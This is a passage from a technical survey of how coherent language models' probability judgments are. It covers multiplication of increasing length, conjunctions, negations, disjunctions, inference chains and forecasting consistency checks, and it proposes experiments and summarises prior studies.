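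Even there, the errors were not fully independent. When Meyerson and colleagues accepted long or badly formatted replies, far more moves had two wrong answers in the first two samples than would be expected if errors were independent. One move needed 18 rounds of voting. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) uses a 196-step computation of MD5, a standard checksum, as further evidence that errors need not compound as badly as a simple calculation suggests. At 99% accuracy per step, that calculation gives a run of this length only a 14% chance of success.

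A tester can use pⁿ as a forecast of accuracy and compare it with the results, but it doesn't work as a consistency check.

### Confidence in the first and last digits

The closest thing to a table of credences by digit count comes from older models. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic*, studied Llama 2 and Mistral-7B on products of two- to five-digit numbers, without written reasoning. They ran each model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, and used the variation in its output to measure confidence in each digit. In one condition they also supplied all the correct digits except the last. These are the average confidences in the correct digit, for factors of equal length:

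| Digits in each factor | Llama 2-13B: first digit | Llama 2-13B: last digit | Llama 2-13B: last digit, others supplied | Mistral-7B: first digit | Mistral-7B: last digit | Mistral-7B: last digit, others supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

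This is the reverse of the difficulty on paper, where the first digit is harder because it can depend on every digit of the factors. For example, the square of 31,622,776,601,683,793,319 begins with a 9, and the square of the next whole number begins with a 1. Gambardella and colleagues suspect that the models round. For 592 × 392, the easier product 600 × 400 = 240,000 gives the correct first digit, 2. Rounding doesn't help with the last digit, which requires only 2 × 2 = 4.

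If these confidences were credences, they would violate the last-digit relation more as the numbers grew. The correct last digit should get a credence of 1 at every length, because it depends only on the factors' final digits. A bettor who multiplied only those digits could buy tickets on the correct last digit from Llama 2-13B at an average price of 0.78 for two-digit factors and 0.13 for five-digit ones. The average profit on a ticket that pays 1 would rise from 0.22 to 0.87 for the same amount of work.

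The readout measures which digit the model writes in the last place, so writing a number of the wrong length also lowers the score. On 592 × 392, both Llama models most often ended the number before writing a sixth digit. They might still have answered a separate question, such as "Is the last digit 4?", confidently and correctly. Each average also covers only ten problems. When one factor had three digits and the other four, Mistral-7B's confidence in the last digit was 0.20 with the factors in one order and 0.70 in the other. The two averages come from different problems, so this difference doesn't establish a failure of the swap relation.

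Newer small models also keep some properties of the right answer when they get the product wrong. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five of them 16,991 multiplications, from one-digit by one-digit up to three-digit by four-digit. Qwen3.5-2B solved only 26.5% of the three-digit by three-digit problems, but its wrong answers across the whole set were off by an average of 1.1%. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. Similarly sized Llama and Gemma models showed no such pattern. Bolton and colleagues recorded answers without credences, but their results suggest that testers should ask about wrong candidates that are close to the product and have the right parity, because a model may give these substantial credence even if it gives almost none to a random number.

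### Predicting success before starting

A model can also state a credence in a claim about itself, such as "I will get this product right". If models could do this well, they would be less confident on longer problems whenever they were less accurate on them.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python problems, with reasoning switched off so that a model could not solve a problem before predicting. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave higher probabilities to the problems they could solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing these from the problems they could not solve, except in the Claude family. In another experiment, models could accept or decline nine paid tasks in a row and saw the outcome of each one they accepted. They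 could solve half of the tasks offered, but even with this feedback they all still predicted success on more than half.

In the third experiment, models worked through longer software tasks and gave a new probability of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Since the final success rate is the same at every step, their average stated probability must have risen. A predictable rise like this is evidence of incoherence over time, because a forecaster who expects to be more confident later should be more confident now. Without knowing which tasks would succeed, a bettor who knew of the drift could buy tickets on success from the model at the start and sell them back later at a profit on average, though not necessarily on every task.

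Results in mathematics are mixed. One measure of a model's self-knowledge is the chance that it gives a higher credence to a problem it solves than to one it fails. Guessing would score 0.5. In *Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment Across Languages and Local Settings* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.500 on mathematics when it stated its confidence before solving and 0.791 when it stated it afterwards. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its predictions scored 0.714 on the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit. Neither experiment varied the length of a calculation. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) varied difficulty on one task and found that overconfidence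 grew as the task got harder, because stated confidence did not fall enough.

### Existing checks of the relations

There is less evidence on the relations themselves. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) mentions earlier work in which large models that were good at ordinary addition gave different answers to A + B and B + A. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026), small networks learned the operations of mathematical groups, including some in which order doesn't matter. Early in training, swapping the inputs almost never changed the networks' answers, because they tended to give the same wrong answer to every question.

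Outside arithmetic, models often violate the rule that credences in competing answers sum to at most 1. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave a confidence for each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. The average total was always above 100%, ranging from about 135% to 243% when the prompt presented the option as the user's answer and from 198% to 315% when it presented the option as the model's own.

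No published study appears to plot credences, accuracy and violations of these relations together against the number of digits. The experiment would be fairly easy to run, because one template can generate every question.

### An experiment on products of increasing length

The sizes should cover the lengths at which models stop being able to multiply. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, while five-digit ones are beyond even frontier models. A tester could use factors of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 digits, with 300 random pairs at each size. Because the arbitrage profit can rise simply with the number of questions, every product should come with the same 25:

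| Questions about each product | Number | Condition on the credences |
|---|---|---|
| Is the product this candidate? | 5 | Sum to at most 1 |
| Is it this candidate, with the factors swapped? | 5 | Same as in the original order |
| Is the last digit 0? Is it 1? (and so on to 9) | 10 | 1 for the correct digit, 0 for the rest |
| Does the product exceed this threshold? | 5 | Never rises with the threshold |

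For 47 × 83, the candidates could be the correct product (3901), a wrong answer the model often gives (such as 3891), and three constructed errors (3921, 3991 and 3902). 3921 has the right last digit and a tens digit of the right parity, 3991 passes casting out nines, and 3902 has the wrong last digit. The thresholds could run from 10% below the product to 10% above it. Once the tester has fixed the last digit, the true product is either one of the five candidates or another number in one of the six ranges that the thresholds create. There are therefore at most 11 atoms at every length, so the linear program for the full arbitrage profit stays small.

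The tester should ask each question in its own conversation and record both the stated number and the probability of "yes" relative to "no". Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning*, instead read the probabilities of complete answers to single-digit sums from one prompt. They add an end marker to each answer so that the probability of 2 does not include the probability of 20. With this method, the total could never exceed 1, even without rescaling, because the model can write only one complete answer at a time, but the swap relation could still fail.

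In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right with maximal reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning, so an uncontrolled reasoning setting could hide any effect of length. The tester should run the whole set with no reasoning, with a fixed token budget, and with a budget that grows as n². The tester should also turn off code tools, because an answer from a calculator reveals little about the model's own credences. Tools don't remove every error anyway. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes failed to use its code tool or miscopied the result.

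When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final token is a poor guide to its confidence. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found that the probabilities of answer tokens in mathematics problems were often close to 1, and that a wrong chain of reasoning can make a wrong answer look almost certain. The tester should therefore average the credence over several complete runs. It also helps to ask each question twice in the original order, because the difference between repeats shows how much of the difference between the two orders is noise.

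For each reasoning setting, the tester finds the size at which the model gets fewer than 5% of products right and continues to at least four times that size, extending the list if necessary. Unlike in the Benford test, the tester can still measure accuracy and Brier scores at these sizes, along with violations. The last-digit, swap and exclusion relations are easy to apply even at these lengths, so a model that still respects them is applying them without knowing the product. If violations appear at the same size at which accuracy collapses, the model's coherence on short products probably came from knowing the answers.

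The tester should report the profit from each relation separately as well as the full arbitrage profit. A model that gives every claim a credence of 0 passes the sum, swap and threshold checks at every length. It fails only on the last digit, where one of the ten claims must get a credence of 1.

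## Conjunctions, negations and chains of inference of increasing depth

When a new claim is built from earlier ones by adding an "and", a "not" or a step of inference, the probability axioms mean that the credences in the earlier claims limit the credence in the new one. How tight this limit is at large depths depends on the operation and on which questions the tester asks. By contrast, no axiom relates a model's confidence on a long multiplication to its confidence on a short one.

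### Bounds on a conjunction of n claims

Let A₁, …, Aₙ be claims with credences p₁, …, pₙ. Their conjunction implies each of them, so its credence cannot exceed the smallest pᵢ. If the conjunction is false, at least one of the claims is false, and the probability that at least one of them is false is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. Therefore

1 − P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) ≤ (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)

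With a credence of 0.9 in every claim, this gives:

| Number of claims | Lowest coherent credence in the conjunction | Highest | Value if the claims are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

These ranges are the narrowest the axioms allow. Suppose each of ten claims has probability 0.9. If the claims are always true or false together, their conjunction also has probability 0.9. If there are ten equally likely situations and a different claim is false in each, the conjunction has probability 0. So a tester who asks only about ten such claims and their conjunction can detect incoherence only when the model rates the conjunction as more probable than one of the claims.

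The arbitrage profit also gives little weight to conjunction credences that are too low. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to each of five claims and 0.3 to their conjunction, which is 0.2 below the lowest coherent value of 0.5. A bettor has to buy the conjunction and sell all five claims to profit, so the gain per unit staked is 0.2/6, or about 0.033. If the conjunction were instead 0.2 above one of its parts, a bet on just those two claims would gain 0.1 per unit staked.

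### Asking about every intermediate conjunction

The range stays narrow if the tester also asks about the first two claims together, the first three, and so on. Let cₖ be the credence in the conjunction of the first k claims. Applying the two-claim bounds to that conjunction and the next claim gives

cₖ₋₁ + pₖ − 1 ≤ cₖ ≤ the smaller of cₖ₋₁ and pₖ

If a model's credence is 0.60 that the first nine claims are all true and 0.90 that the tenth is true, coherence requires its credence in all ten to be between 0.50 and 0.60. When the kth claim is added, the width of this range is at most 1 − pₖ, where pₖ is the credence in that claim alone. Here that limit is 0.10, and it does not depend on how many claims came before.

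These steps catch every incoherence in the 2n − 1 credences, because if they all pass, we can build a distribution that reproduces the credences. We add one claim at a time and make Aₖ true with probability cₖ/cₖ₋₁ if all the earlier claims are true, and with probability (pₖ − cₖ)/(1 − cₖ₋₁) if any of them is false. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1 exactly when the step for Aₖ passes. (If a denominator is 0, that case never arises.) Nine checks are therefore enough to establish coherence for ten claims, even though ten claims allow 1,024 combinations of true and false.

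Comparing only neighbouring conjunctions can understate the size of a violation, because small errors can add up. If the credence rises by 0.01 with each added claim, comparing neighbours gives an arbitrage profit of only 0.005, while comparing two conjunctions ten steps apart gives 0.05.

A model can also pass every step with implausible numbers. Suppose it gives 0.9 to each of a hundred claims, and 0.85 to the first two together, the first three together, and so on up to all hundred. These credences are coherent, and they would be sensible if the claims were nearly always all true or all false, but they are absurd for unrelated claims. To expose the problem, the tester has to ask for the model's credence in each new claim given that all the earlier ones are true. By the product rule, cₖ must equal cₖ₋₁ times this conditional credence. If the model gives the next claim 0.9 on that condition,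 its credence in the longer conjunction should be 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, not 0.85.

Applying the product rule at each step is a better check than multiplying ten conditional credences and comparing the product with the final answer. If a model rounds its answers to the nearest 0.05, a stated 0.95 could stand for anything from 0.925 to 0.975. The product of ten such credences could then be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.78.

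### Conditional credences in practice

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested the product rule on 2,500 texts from three datasets that group specific labels into broad categories. The models tested were Jev and Laya, a small open model that also returns probabilities for a list of options. Joy asked each model for the probability of each category, the probability of each label assuming a category, and the probabilities of all the labels directly. A category's probability times a label's probability within that category should equal the probability the model gives the label directly.

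For Jev, the probability of the correct label differed between the two routes by 0.21 to 0.31 on average, depending on the dataset. On CLINC150, a collection of user requests, Jev chose the right label 91.0% of the time when asked directly and 68.1% of the time when Joy multiplied its answers. Laya improved from 23.1% to 44.4%, so multiplying does not always make answers worse.

Some of this mismatch comes from the names of the categories. For the query "can you help me pay my electricity bill", Jev gave a direct probability of 1 to the correct label, paying a bill. The dataset files that label under banking, but Jev gave the highest probability to the category "utility" and 0 to banking, so the product was 0. The category question did not list the labels in each category, and a reader could reasonably have chosen "utility" as well. Joy therefore limits the conclusion to whether an application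 can safely combine such answers.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, read conditional credences from the internal activity of 12 models. They trained small classifiers to label statements as true, false or neither, and applied them to sentences of the form "Given x, P". The credences in P, x and the conditional were rarely exactly coherent, but the median adjustment needed to make them coherent was only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject. This is a weaker test than the product rule, because the coherence conditions in their three-valued logic are mostly inequalities. For example, the probability that "Given x, P" is true must not exceed the probability that P is true. The classifiers' training data included conditionals labelled by a truth table, which may account for some of the coherence.

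### Experiments on conjunctions

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, including these two:

- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
- P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

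As in people, the average deviation depended on how many more terms the sum added than it subtracted. In human data, balanced sums like the first average close to zero, and the second averages above zero. The larger model in each pair had an average deviation closer to zero, but no model was coherent.

A constant pull towards 0.5 would produce this pattern. Zhu and Griffiths favour a model of human judgment in which a reasoner imagines N cases, counts those where the event occurs, and combines the count with a prior of strength β. The average answer for an event with underlying probability θ is then (Nθ + β)/(N + 2β). With N = 10 and β = 1, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.83 and a probability of 0 becomes 0.083. The distortions cancel in a sum with equal numbers of positive and negative terms, but each extra positive term adds some distortion.

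If the same distortion applied to larger families, incoherence would grow even though the error in each answer did not. Two yes-or-no claims have four combinations, whose credences should sum to 1 but would sum to 1.17. Five claims have 32 combinations, whose credences would sum to 3.5. The arbitrage profit, which is the excess divided by the number of tickets, would rise only from 0.04 to 0.08. As a conjunction got longer, the credence in it would level off at about 0.083 instead of falling towards 0.

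Later models do much better on simple checks. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked for the probability that Donald Trump would win a state and the probability that Joe Biden would win it. The sum of the two answers differed from 1 by an average of 0.00004 for GPT-5 and 0.248 for people. In the English-language results of *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10% of the time.

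Good results on well-known problems can be misleading. In a classic psychology task, people read about a person and often judge that the person is more likely to have a certain job and belong to an activist group than to have the job. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave Jev the original task and an edited version, 500 times each. Jev answered the original correctly every time but always got the edited version wrong, assigning the correct option an average probability below 3%. It may have learned the answer to the famous version without learning the rule that a conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts.

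A related mistake is to infer from "probably A" and "probably B" that A and B are probably both true. Two claims with a credence of 0.6 each can have a conjunction as improbable as 0.2. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on fifteen question templates, one of which was this inference. Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions whose answer was yes and its accuracy on questions whose answer was no. Only 9 models beat chance, because most favoured one answer whatever the question. The models were mostly open and did not include the version of GPT-5 that did well with numbers. Yes-or-no questions about "probably" also test something different from numerical credences, so the two results can both be right.

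### Repeated negation

To be coherent, a model that gives claim A a credence of p must give 1 − p to "it is false that A", p to "it is false that it is false that A", and so on. This condition fixes an exact credence at every depth, whereas the range allowed for a conjunction can change as conjuncts are added.

The depth at which a model fails can reveal how it misreads the sentence. A model that ignores negation gives the same credence at every depth, so it fails at odd depths. A model that treats any number of negations as one passes at depth one and fails at depth two. Neither mistake is visible when the credence in the original claim is 0.5, so the tester should choose claims with credences well away from 0.5. The tester should also compare each credence with the credence in the original claim, not just with its neighbour. In the sequence 0.90, 0.12, 0.86, 0.16, 0.82, neighbouring credences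 always sum to within 0.02 of 1, but the credence in the claim has drifted from 0.90 to 0.82 after four negations.

Li and colleagues tested something close to double negation in their study of Jev and Qwen3.8-27B. Two of their six labels, "contradiction" and "negative", already denote falsity, so "the label is not contradiction" is a double negative in meaning. With Qwen's token probabilities, these two labels had the smallest average errors in the sum of the credences in a label and its negation (0.105 and 0.114), though one might expect them to have the largest. The error for "entailment" was 0.477, as Qwen gave on average only 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment". When Li and colleagues left out the two double-negative labels, Qwen's overall error rose from 0.293 to 0.385, while Jev's fell slightly, from 0.064 to 0.057.

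These results rule out double negatives as the cause of Qwen's incoherence on this task, but they provide little evidence about deeper negation. The labels differ in meaning as well as polarity, and no question contained two explicit negations.

The wording of a negation can also affect accuracy. Hasan and colleagues compared questions such as "Is it incorrect that…?" with "Is it not correct that…?" and found accuracy gaps of up to 64 percentage points between questions with the same meaning. English speakers often use the second form to invite agreement. A tester who stacks negations should therefore use one wording throughout, such as "it is false that", because the effect of a change in wording could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of depth.

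### When "A or B" gets less than A

For claims that can be true together, the credence in "A₁ or … or Aₙ" must be at least the largest credence in any single claim and at most the sum of the credences in each. This range widens with n, much as it does for conjunctions. If at most one of the claims can be true, the credence must equal the sum, so the check stays strict for any number of claims.

Li and colleagues used three labels of which exactly one applied. Averaged over the labels, coherent credences must therefore be 1/3 for "the label is X" and 2/3 for its opposite, whatever the correct label is. These were the actual averages:

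| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Is the label not X? | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Is the label either Y or Z? | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.43 | not asked |

Jev assigned too much credence to single labels and too little to pairs, so its credence in "Y or Z" was on average 0.137 lower than the sum of its credences in Y and Z. Qwen's token probabilities for the opposite of a label were too low whether or not the question contained the word "not", which suggests that negation was not the only problem. Both models sometimes assigned more credence to a single label than to a statement it implies. The difference was more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks for Jev and 14.5% for Qwen's token readout.

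The effect is larger in some models that answer questions about images. In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) studied the d3 family of open models, which assign a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question. They repeated questions after merging some options. When asked where a guitar was relative to a dog, the smallest model gave "upper left" a probability of 0.98. It gave the merged option "upper left or bottom right" a probability of 0.31.

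Across 3,427 merged options, this model gave the merged option an average of 11.5 percentage points less than the sum of its parts. In 31% of cases, the merged option was at least 5 points below its most probable part, which no probability distribution allows. This happened about as often when the model had answered the original question correctly (32%) as when it had not (29%). Reordering the options also changed the probabilities, but too little to explain the shortfall. The average shortfall was about 9 points in the three medium-sized models and 5.4 points in the largest, which has 26 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not remove the shortfall.

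Noh and colleagues also tried to predict the probability of a merged option from its parts, measuring each probability relative to the options left unmerged. In every model they compared, the average of the parts was a better predictor than their sum. If models average, adding an improbable alternative to a probable one lowers their credence in the merged option, when it should raise it slightly. Adding more improbable alternatives could lower it further, so lists of increasing length would be a useful family to test.

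### Uncertainty along a chain of inference

When several premises imply a conclusion, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. By the same argument as for conjunctions, its probability of being false is therefore at most the sum of the premises' probabilities of being false. Dragonevskiy credits this result to the philosophers Patrick Suppes and Ernest Adams, who published it in the 1960s and 1970s.

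Consider a chain of n inferences that starts from a claim with credence p₀. Each step combines the previous conclusion with m new premises, each with a credence of at least 1 − ε. One step adds at most mε to the probability of being wrong, so after n steps

1 − P(conclusion) ≤ (1 − p₀) + nmε

If the model's credences break the rule by up to δ at each step, the right-hand side becomes (1 − p₀) + n(mε + δ).

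Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 that a ship leaves port on time and, for each of the ten legs of its voyage, a credence of 0.98 that the leg is free of delay. If the ship is on time at one port and the next leg has no delay, it is on time at the next port. To be coherent, the model's credence that the ship completes the tenth leg on time must be at least 1 − (0.05 + 10 × 0.02) = 0.75. A tolerance of 0.01 per step lowers this minimum to 0.65. If the eleven premises are independent, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.78. Even without the tolerance, the minimum would fall to zero for a voyage of 48 legs.

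Asking about every port keeps the check useful on long voyages. If the credence in being on time at the ninth port is 0.90, the credence for the tenth must be at least 0.88. Unlike the credence in a conjunction, it has no matching upper limit, because a ship that falls behind may make up the time.

### Is overconfidence in the conclusion exploitable?

A model's credences in the premises set a minimum for its credence in the conclusion, but no maximum. A model that is certain the ship will reach the tenth port on time is therefore coherent, because the ship could recover from an earlier delay. No bets on the premises and the conclusion can guarantee a profit against it. This contradicts Dragonevskiy's argument that a bettor can exploit a model that is more confident in a conclusion than its premises justify, which would let a tester catch overconfident reasoning without an answer key.

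To make overconfidence exploitable, the tester needs a further constraint that puts a ceiling on the conclusion. There are several ways to get one.

*The conclusion requires the premises.* If the ship cannot make up lost time, it is on time at the tenth port only if it left on time and no leg had a delay. The conclusion is then equivalent to a conjunction, so its credence cannot exceed 0.95, the credence in the least probable premise. A credence of 0.99 would give a bettor a profit of 0.02 per unit staked, which is half of the 0.04 excess over that limit. Dragonevskiy puts the profit at the whole excess. A credence of 0.90 would still pass the check, though it is well above the 0.78 that would be correct if the premises were independent.

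Another ceiling on the credence in the conclusion depends on how probable the conclusion is if some premise is false. Let c be the credence that all the premises are true, and r the credence in the conclusion given that at least one is false. The credence in the conclusion must then be c + r(1 − c). With c = 0.78 and r = 0.1, this is about 0.80, and any other answer is exploitable. The value of r depends on the kind of question. A long multiplication with a wrong step rarely gives the right product, so r is close to 0. On a yes-or-no question, a faulty argument may still reach the right answer half the time. In that case r is 0.5 and, with the same c, the credence in the answer should be 0.89.

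An argument for the opposite conclusion limits how high a coherent credence can be. If the model gives probability 0.4 to a storm that would certainly delay the ship's arrival at the tenth port, its credence that the ship arrives there on time must be at most 0.6 to be coherent. This limit follows from applying the same additive bound to the negation of the conclusion.

Dragonevskiy's theorem concerns credences that exceed "the bound implied by the enforced constraints", and it is correct if those constraints include an upper bound on credence in the derived claim. The theorem's inference rules do not supply one, so the broader claim that overconfidence about a derived claim creates an arbitrage opportunity does not follow.

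### How deep the experiments go

Dragonevskiy measured the arbitrage profit on short inferences in four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using at most three claims at a time. One test used transitive inferences, such as concluding that A is higher than C because A is higher than B and B is higher than C. The average profit against the smallest model was only 0.004 on this test, compared with 0.070 on conjunctions. The largest model looked more coherent overall, but nearly all its credences were close to 0 or 1, and this saturation explains at least part of the improvement.

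Profits were far larger on inferences from "A" and "if A then B" to "B", with medians between 0.345 and 0.500. Dragonevskiy warns that these figures depend on the meaning of "if". The test treats "if A then B" as true whenever A is false or B is true, which is not how people normally use the words. Under this reading, a model that accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion gives a profit of at most 1/3, because the bettor needs three tickets. A model that rejects both "A" and "if A then B" gives a profit of up to 1/2. All these medians exceed 1/3, so they must partly reflect disagreement about the meaning of "if" and are not good evidence that the models reason badly from premises to conclusions.

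Researchers have hardly varied depth in this work. Zhu and Griffiths combined two events, Joy used two levels of labels, and Dragonevskiy stopped at three claims. *Latent Coherence* includes conjunctions linked through an unstated fact, and Matta and colleagues asked two-step questions, but neither study asked one form of question at increasing depths. These studies therefore don't show how incoherence changes with depth for conjunctions, negations or chains of inference. Repeated negation would be the easiest to test first, because coherence requires an exact credence at every depth and a single template can produce all the questions.

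## Consistency tests on forecasts

Researchers now test coherence mainly on forecasts, largely because nobody can look up the answers. A model cannot have memorized the winner of next year's election. Past events make less reliable tests because their outcomes may be in the model's training text.

Some forecasting questions can also be ordered by implication. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a candidate winning by at least 1% of the vote or by at least 5%. Winning by at least 5% implies winning by at least 1%, so a coherent forecaster cannot give it the higher credence. Adding more margins turns the pair into an indexed family. Dates work the same way, since anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2035. This ordering applies only to questions about whether something happens by a date. A party holding the presidency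 in 2030 does not imply that it will hold it in 2035, or the reverse, so those two questions have no fixed order.

A ladder tests only the order of the credences. A model that gives 0.4 to every margin passes, even though its answers imply zero probability of a win by between 1% and 5%. To catch this, the tester also has to ask for the model's credence in that range, which must equal the difference between its credences for the 1% and 5% margins.

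The spacing of the steps also affects how often a model reverses their order. Suppose the right credences are 0.60 for a 1% margin and 0.35 for a 5% margin, and each answer has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The model will reverse the order about once in 5,000 tries. If the margins are 1% and 1.1%, with right credences of 0.600 and 0.595, the same model will reverse them 47% of the time. A tester who compares ladders of different lengths should therefore keep the spacing fixed and report the size of the reversals. The arbitrage profit for a whole ladder is half the largest reversal between any two steps.

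### The first tests, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes consistency checks as a way to find mistakes in models that outperform the people judging them. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. The paper applies these checks to chess engines and legal judgments as well as to forecasts.

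For forecasting, they wrote or collected 380 sets of related questions and scored each violation from 0 to 1. The last two columns show how often the score exceeded 0.2:

| Check | What it compares | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A claim and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Four wordings of one question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts for five different years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
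| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) and P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation explains little of this. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same question four times without rewording it, only 6% of sets exceeded 0.2. Misreading explains more, at least for negation. In many of the worst cases, GPT-3.5 overlooked the word "not", or reasoned correctly and then gave the probability of the original event.

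GPT-4 improved greatly on every check except Bayes' rule, and Fluri and colleagues suggest that more complex checks could keep exposing failures as models improve. Andrews and Sarkar similarly found more incoherence in stock forecasts with richer logical relations. But the scoring exaggerates the contrast in the table. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 scores 0.2, while for negation the sum has to be off from 1 by 0.2 to get the same score.

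The monotonicity check is the closest early example of an indexed family. It has 50 sets of questions, each asking for a forecast for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. Some ask for the men's 100-metre record, and others for a running total, such as the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest. The models gave quantities instead of credences, but the constraint is still strict. Because the record time cannot rise, the median forecast for a later year must not be higher than the one for an earlier year.

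The score for this check is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the expected order. It ignores the size of a mistake. A forecast that swaps two neighbouring years scores 0.05, whether it has the record getting slower by a hundredth of a second or a whole second. With the usual treatment of ties, a forecast that the record will stand until 2036 and fall by 2040 scores 0.15, although it is consistent.

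A tester could use the same material to elicit credences by asking for the probability that the record will be below 9.50 seconds by each date. Varying the target time as well as the date would give a grid of questions. The credence must never fall as the date gets later, and never rise as the target gets faster.

### Ten checks and their correlation with accuracy

Paleka and colleagues extended this work to ten checks, measured them on a common scale, and tested whether more consistent models also forecast better. They needed questions with known answers that were not in the models' training data. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and made 1,000 more from news articles published in July and August 2024. GPT-4o turned the articles into yes-or-no questions and wrote variations on some of them, such as a question about Pakistan's harvest based on one about India's.

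GPT-4o then wrote the related questions. For checks that combine separate events, a model first rated how much sense each combination made, to avoid questions such as whether SpaceX will reach a certain value given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows. In a further call, GPT-4o rejected sets that lacked the required logical relation. This left 5,000 sets, 500 for each check.

The eight models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. Several answered both with and without written reasoning. o1-preview was tested on only 50 sets per check because of the cost. A set failed if it scored at least 0.01 on the logarithmic metric.

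Each correlation below is between forecasters' average violation on that metric and their Brier scores. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The last column gives o1-mini's failure rate on sets based on forecasting-site questions.

| Check | Condition | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
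| Negation | P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | Equal credences in equivalent claims | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% |
| And | P(A and B) within the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% |
| Or | P(A or B) within the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% |
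| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not-A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% |
| Conditional | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |
| Double conditional | The product rule for three claims | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not-B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The two product-rule checks predict accuracy best overall. One likely reason is that a forecaster cannot pass them by answering 0.5 to every question. That strategy satisfies seven of the ten checks, including negation and expected evidence. It fails the two product-rule checks and the "but" check, which correlate most strongly with accuracy on the news questions.

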